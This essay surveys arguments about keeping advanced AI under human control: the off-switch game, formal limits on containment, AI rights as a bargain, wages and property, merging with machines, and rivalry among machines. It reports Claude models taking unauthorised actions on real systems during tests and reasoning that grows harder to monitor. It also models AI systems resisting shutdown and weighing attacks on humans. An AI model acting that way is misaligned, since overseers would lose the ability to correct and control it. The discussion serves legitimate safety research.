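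A machine might also accept correction because it is uncertain what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the "off-switch game". In a simplified version, a machine is considering an action that it estimates has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. If the machine proposes the action first, and the owner always switches it off when the action is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6. A machine whose only goal is to achieve what its owner wants will therefore not disable the switch.

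Owners make mistakes, however. If the owner decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, proposing the action is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. In general, the machine does better to defer only if the owner is less likely than the machine to be wrong. Once the machine is 95 per cent sure that an action is good, it has a reason to bypass any owner who is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. The machines that know most therefore have the least reason to defer. A machine whose aims are wrong has no such reason, because it isn't trying to give the owner what he wants. A firm rule like Microsoft's avoids the first problem but not the second.

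A perfectly obedient machine would carry out wicked orders. A machine with strong values might refuse them, but it might also refuse correction that it thought harmful. Kutasov and colleagues found a workable compromise in their experiments. When they generated training examples, the most effective instruction was for the model to object openly to rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. People accept roughly this arrangement with civil servants and with armies under civilian control.

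### The means of stopping a machine

In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* (2000), Whitby and his co-author considered the more physical precautions. They recommended failsafe mechanisms, systems that watch one another, ethical programming and, perhaps most importantly, leaving final decisions to humans. They accepted that none of these would be infallible, so they also wanted people to be careful about letting intelligent machines spread everywhere, and to look closely at any law that required citizens to use a particular technology. They added, a little mischievously, that one of the best ways to make sure technology is always with you is to have it implanted, as Warwick had done.

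They thought a takeover was possible but improbable, and trusted those in power to put the safeguards in place. Governments and companies have since put AI into many products, so the advice against making it ubiquitous has had little effect. The advice is still good, because people can more easily switch off a machine that runs one factory than one that runs every factory, however loyal either machine is.

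People also need to know when to use the switch. Developers can read a language model's written reasoning, which often reveals what it is trying to do, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect the model's internal activity directly. If this succeeds, overseers will no longer have to rely on what the model writes, and the two precautions will be less likely to fail together.

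### A theorem about harmful programs

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. People who think mathematics has already shown that control is impossible usually cite this proof.

Their proof depends on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can do this for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the procedure to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When given its own text, the contrary program runs for ever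 if the procedure predicts that it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts that it won't. The procedure is therefore wrong about at least one program.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm. For any program *T* that runs sealed off from the outside world, one can write a longer program that runs *T* and then, if *T* stops, harms people. The longer program is harmful if and only if *T* stops. Anyone who could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore always tell whether *T* stops, which is impossible.

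"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" concludes that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, since it could run any program and would take in information as complex as the world itself. But the paper's proof is about a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, and people don't need one. A cautious checker can answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know". If its operators run only the programs that it proves safe, they will reject many harmless ones but never run a harmful one. Engineers can also write programs that are easy to check. For example, a program will always stop if it has a fixed number of steps and repeats none of them. In 2009 researchers completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires.

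An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows the difference between deciding whether every program will stop and deciding whether particular ones will. They discuss very simple abstract machines with five working states. The longest-running one then known to stop did so after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody could prove that about 40 others would run for ever. No general method can settle such questions for machines of every size. But in 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, confirming that 47,176,870 steps is the maximum for a five-state machine that stops.

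Alfonseca and colleagues reply that proofs of this kind work only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence meant to fight epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole world as its input. They are right that the world is the difficult part, because proving that a program will never harm anyone would require a mathematical definition of harm and an accurate model of everything the program could affect. Modern AI makes this harder, because training produces billions of numbers that no engineer wrote. Narrower proofs are more realistic. Engineers might prove that the software around a model will never pass on a command to a power station unless two people have approved it, without proving anything about the model's aims. Such a proof would not protect against a bribed engineer or a hardware error.

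The theorem applies to any sufficiently general class of programs, intelligent or not, and people use word processors and aircraft software without a procedure that can judge every possible program. The theorem therefore supports Yampolskiy's doubt that anyone can guarantee safety for arbitrary machines, but it is not evidence that machines will dominate.

### When both precautions failed

Both precautions failed together on a small scale in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and an outside firm's misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was allowed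 to use the internet but took unauthorised actions there.

Anthropic blamed poor operational security, the three models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation would have contained the models despite these faults, and models with better aims would have done no damage with the same access. Isolation failed because of an ordinary human mistake, so the two precautions can fail together even if no machine plans it.

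Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger of catastrophe from the company's models in a similar way. It argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It rates safeguards as "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model's misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is hidden and appears everywhere. The company is therefore less confident in its controls when its training has failed most completely, much as in the last row of the table of invented figures.

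In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument. They agreed as a best guess that the risk in July 2026 was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They based this fairly brief review on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

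This is probably the most important judgement on the two precautions in 2026, because limited capability keeps models safer and developers are working to remove that limit. If better models arrive before better training and controls, the risk will rise even if nobody becomes more careless. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. With much more access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

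Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that techniques which work on current AI but fail on more powerful systems could create a false sense of security. They also separated the tasks of understanding a machine, instructing it and controlling it. The distinction is useful because a developer can give a model clear instructions and have the means to shut it down, yet not understand it well enough to know when to do so.

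### A friendly master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that machines far more powerful than people would be a disaster even if the work on aims succeeded completely and the machines were sincerely kind to us. He begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we're lucky, machines might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks we should avoid depending on that sort of luck, even if it lasts.

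He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. In Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests and opinions of those affected. A horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose can go wherever it likes, but it isn't free, because the rider can pick up the reins at any moment. Likewise, the subjects of a kind dictator are unfree even if he never gives them an unwelcome order.

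Sparrow considers a machine that consults people and does only what they ask. Democratic governments do something similar, and republican philosophers consider the citizens of democracies free. But citizens can contest a government's decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would listen to them only as long as it chose. Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people would try to please a superintelligence, as dogs try to please their owners.

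Sparrow argues that even a friendly machine guaranteed never to want to harm us would still dominate us if it could harm us whenever it wanted. People would be free only if the machine could not act against their interests, perhaps because its design made it unable even to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would count as a genuine agent. A fixed idea of human interests could also stop matching what people want. He concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

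Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. God, as many philosophers conceive of him, is more powerful than any machine, and nobody could overthrow him or face him as an equal. If Sparrow is right, anyone who values freedom should hope that God does not exist. Many people hope that he does, including some who don't believe it, so Luck thinks they must reject one of Sparrow's premises. He also denies that built-in limits prevent something from being an agent, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

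The second point is convincing, and it strengthens the case for building machines with fixed limits. The comparison with God is less damaging to Sparrow. Some people accept its conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, has written that he hopes there is no God. Those who do want God to exist usually think of him as good by nature, whereas fallible engineers would have to make a machine good and then check that they had succeeded.

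A different reply is that nobody meets Sparrow's standard even now. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that enough of any person's fellow citizens could always combine to interfere with that person's life. If freedom requires that nobody could do this, no one has ever been free. A republican can answer that such a group would be hard to organise, and that its members would have reasons to hold back, such as the risk of becoming the next victims. Domination would then be a matter of degree, and a single machine that needed no allies and ran no risks would be near the top of the scale.

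Sparrow's argument is therefore still a reason to prefer the power to stop machines over a promise that they will be kind. Good aims alone can make a machine a kind master instead of a cruel one, but it is still a master. Good aims can help prevent domination only if people also keep some means of refusing, or if the machines cannot change their own limits. Whether freedom is worth what people might have to give up for it is a separate question. Luck cites the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said that we want to be "the family pet", and Sparrow himself allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become a machine's pet. Hinton thinks we face those circumstances, because he believes that a machine that doesn't look after us will replace us.

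## Sharing the world by law, trade or merger

Some people would accept living alongside machines that are as capable as humans or more capable, but not living as their pets. They hope that people can keep legal rights, property or useful work that the machines have reason to respect, or that people can merge with the machines.

### The same law for both sides

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about machines' values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, he points out that people already use trade, contracts, treaties and courts to keep the peace with foreigners whose values they don't share. This requires each side to know what behaviour to expect and to speak a language the other can translate.

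Hanson thinks fear of robots is mostly a fear of strangers, which made sense for distant ancestors who had no way to keep the peace with people they didn't know. He takes two other fears more seriously. One is that richer robots may outbid people for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, although this would be less of a problem if the robots preferred mountains. The other is war and theft, which he would prevent with better ways to make commitments and monitor others.

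His main advice is that people and robots should live intermingled and settle disputes between the two groups through the same institutions they use within each group. A machine that robbed people would then weaken the rules that protect its own property from other machines. It would also need majority support, and any machine it approached might report it. Machines that joined in would show that a majority can rob a minority, and they might be in the next minority.

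This last deterrent is weak if the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else. In 1942 the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, many of whom lost farms and businesses, while other Americans' property stayed as safe as before. Humans and machines are at least as easy to tell apart as people of different ancestry, so machines could rob people without fearing for their own property. Someone must also be willing to enforce the law, as the Cherokees found after winning in the Supreme Court.

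### Rights as a bargain

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to explain why machines might choose to live under human law. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability that have some goals people don't want and can predict how people will react. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. If it pursues its own goals, the owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system will want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein score each outcome.

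| | Machines attack | Machines leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, machines 0 |
| Humans leave machines alone | Humans 0, machines 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack here means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would get if neither attacked. Threats of punishment don't help, because the machines already expect people to shut them down.

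Giving machines a legal right not to be deleted works only with some scores. People would still make machines work for them, but would have to treat them better. If this moves 1,500 points from humans to machines, obedient machines get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the machines alone. But if an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would satisfy both sides, because the machines would need more than 1,000 and that would leave humans with less than 3,000. Machines might also doubt that people would keep a promise that lowered their own score so much.

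Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving machines the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A machine could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

This calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, which is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000, and attacking is always better. The total passes 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade. With one trade a day, that limit is about 20 per cent a year, and a fairly patient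 party would discount by less. With one a month, the limit is only 0.7 per cent a year. A chance that trade will end has the same effect as impatience, so a machine that expects to stop needing people soon has less to lose by attacking.

Each side must also trust the other, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, a side does better to attack if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack immediately. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains possible, but think granting rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

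They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. Machines might also one day manage without human workers, which none of these groups could do.

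### When one side stops needing the other

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their bargain fails once people have nothing to offer, or once machines can win a war while losing almost nothing. In their example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and either side is equally likely to win. Each side then expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. But if machines had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, they would expect 94 per cent from fighting. They would then prefer peace only if it left people with less than 6 per cent of everything.

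Rights could even help machines reach that position. A machine might obey the law while it grew rich, buy better chips or weapons, and attack once it no longer needed people. The planters who overthrew Hawaii's queen had also grown rich through trade. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. Machines could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they might have to keep records of how they used their computing power. They would have no right to reproduce and no general right to privacy. People might also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips if machines attacked, since losing it would hurt machines much more than people.

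These restrictions are sensible, but they conflict with Hanson's advice because they make the law distinguish between humans and machines. Every machine with plans of its own would have a reason to seek their repeal. But without them, machines could more easily become powerful enough that they no longer need the bargain.

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that machines cannot feel pain or love, so any kindness they showed would rest on calculation and could change "in a single processing cycle". Salib and Goldstein's bargain doesn't rely on kindness, but it also rests on calculation, which could change very quickly if a robot could repair computers more cheaply than people do.

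### Who answers for a machine

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told scientists at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons". According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he warned that giving machines rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront "a faceless entity".

For example, a company might set up an AI system as a separate legal person with $1 million of property. If the system does $50 million of damage and nobody else is liable, its victims lose $49 million, and the company keeps whatever it has earned from the system. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring insurance or by holding the developer liable as well. The Pope's objection is therefore strongest against personhood that replaces human liability. The objection is harder to answer if a machine left its developer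 years ago and has rewritten itself since.

Yoshua Bengio has a different objection. In a Guardian interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights*, he says that giving AIs rights would eventually mean that "we're not allowed to shut them down". Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that this doesn't follow under American law. Governments can dissolve corporations, so giving a machine corporate rights would not prevent a shutdown. Even if a future machine had a right to continued existence like a person's, the law could still require a switch that suspended it and saved its state, much as it allows quarantine and detention before trial. They don't recommend building such machines.

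They make a good case that judges could allow a shutdown, but engineers would still have to carry it out. A week-long hearing would be useless against a machine that could copy itself elsewhere in an hour, so officials would need the power to suspend it before the hearing.

### What an hour of human work is worth

Salib and Goldstein think people could still sell their work to machines that were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by performing it. They imagine a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She is better off paying an accountant $300 to spend an hour on it, because doing it herself would mean giving up $500 in earnings.

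The same reasoning applies to machines. In an hour, a machine might produce 10,000 designs or repair 100 computers, while a person could produce one design or repair one computer. The machine gives up 100 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the machine gives the person 50 designs for each repair, both gain.

However, a machine will pay a human no more for work than it would cost to have a machine do it. If a machine rents for $1 an hour and does in that hour what takes a human 100 hours, nobody has a reason to pay a human more than 1 cent an hour for that work. The highest possible wage is the machine's hourly rent divided by the number of human hours it replaces each hour.

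| Machine's rent per hour | Human hours replaced by one machine hour | Highest human wage per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 | $0.10 |
| $1 | 100 | $0.01 |
| $100 | 100 | $1 |
| $2,000 | 100 | $20 |

Gains from trade therefore don't guarantee people a living. The low rents in the table are plausible, since an advanced chip that costs $31,000 and lasts four years works out to about 90 cents an hour before electricity. A machine might need many chips, though. The economist Noah Smith, whose argument Salib and Goldstein follow, expects machines to have such valuable uses that it would be wasteful to give them work people could do. Their rent would then stay high, as in the last row. But high rents encourage companies to build more chip factories, which would bring the rent down.

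A wage of 1 cent an hour wouldn't necessarily mean starvation, because cheap machine labour would make many goods cheaper. But producing food takes land and energy, which machines may also need. About a fifth of a hectare of cropland feeds one person. Solar panels on the same land could run roughly 20 advanced chips, which would rent for about $175,000 a year at $1 an hour each. Even if the chips and panels cost nearly that much, the profit could easily exceed the few hundred dollars the crop would fetch. Salib and Goldstein concede that people lose their comparative advantage if machines are mainly short of energy, which people need to live, but think the advantage could last if machines are mainly short of chips.

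Hanson mentions that when cars replaced horses, most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. The horses could still pull carts as well as before, but they owned no land to graze on.

### Living on property

Hanson thinks that modest savings and secure property rights could support many people's descendants even if wages collapsed. If $100,000 earns 10 per cent a year, its owner can spend $10,000 a year without touching the savings. But if the economy also grows by 10 per cent a year, it will be 117 times larger after fifty years, while the savings will be the same size. The owner could still buy goods that machines make cheaply, but much less land. Owning a farm and its power supply would therefore be safer than having enough money to buy food. People who had no property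 when wages fell would need help from relatives, charities or the state.

Property rights are worth little unless someone enforces them. If machines did all the policing and judging, as they might after gradual disempowerment, human owners would rely on machines to protect them from other machines. The machines might do this because their own property depended on the same courts. Developers could also train machines to obey the law for its own sake, as recommended in a proposal cited by Salib and Goldstein, but their obedience would be only as reliable as the training. Owners would be safer if people also controlled something that machines could not easily replace, such as the factories that make their chips.

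### Joining the machines

Warwick wanted people to keep up with machines by connecting to them. In *Professor cyborg*, a 1999 Salon profile, he argued that machines have better memories than people and can detect X-rays and infrared light. He therefore thought it necessary to link machine intelligence to the human brain, and called this "a race against time". In 1998 he had a glass capsule of electronics under the skin of his arm for nine days, which opened doors and turned on lights as he walked around his building. In 2002 surgeons connected 100 electrodes to a nerve in his arm, and he used them to control a robotic hand.

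Brain implants can do much more in 2026, but their established uses are medical. Deep-brain stimulators reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Other implants, including those made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, let paralysed people move a cursor by imagining the movement. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis reported that an implant could turn a man's attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent accuracy, after motor neurone disease had made him very hard to understand. These implants restore lost abilities, whereas Warwick's plan requires one that helps a healthy person think as well as an advanced machine.

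Even with a perfect connection, the brain might be too slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits of information a second, although their senses take in vastly more. If a task takes ten hours and the biological brain must do one of them, a faster machine cannot reduce the total below an hour. A machine a thousand times as fast as a person could do the whole task alone in 36 seconds. Merged people would be under pressure to leave more and more to the machine part.

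People could approve only the most important decisions. This might keep them in charge, but it is ordinary supervision, which doesn't require merging with machines.

Implants would also make people more dependent on machines, as *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* hinted. More than 350 people had received artificial retinas from the company Second Sight before it ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting the devices. Some recipients went blind again when their devices failed. An implant that helped someone think would give its maker much more power over them. Warwick himself said that linking your brain to a computer makes you something different, and that "your values and judgment will change". If so, people might not mind giving up control, because the implant would have changed what they wanted.

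### Rivalry among machines

Hanson's case for shared law is stronger if there are many independent machines, because a machine more powerful than all the others together would not need anyone's consent. But Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies with the same goals might act as one party, so counting copies could overstate the number of independent machines.

Machines that were real rivals might compete for human support. If two groups of machines each had 45 per cent of the world's power and humans had the other 10, either group could win with human help, so both would have a reason to offer people good terms. If one group grew to 55 per cent, it could ignore the humans. An ally with only 1 per cent would seldom be worth much. That share of the vote can decide a close election, but nobody can measure military strength so precisely. People would therefore become less useful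 as allies as machines grew stronger, even if the machines stayed evenly matched.

Rivals can also cooperate at a weaker party's expense, as Poland's neighbours did when they partitioned it. Two groups of machines that both wanted farmland could divide it between them without a fight. If they fought, people could suffer whoever won, as neutral Belgium did in 1914 when Germany invaded it to reach France.

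Economic rivalry would also bring people both benefits and harms. Machines that competed to sell medicines would make them cheaper, but those that competed for work would push down human wages.

Rivalry is more promising if some of the machines are loyal to people, which Andrew and Carlsmith were counting on. It could also help while people still own the power stations that every group of machines needs, because people could refuse electricity to any group that didn't let its rivals inspect its designs and report what they found. Once the machines had their own power stations, people could no longer make this threat.
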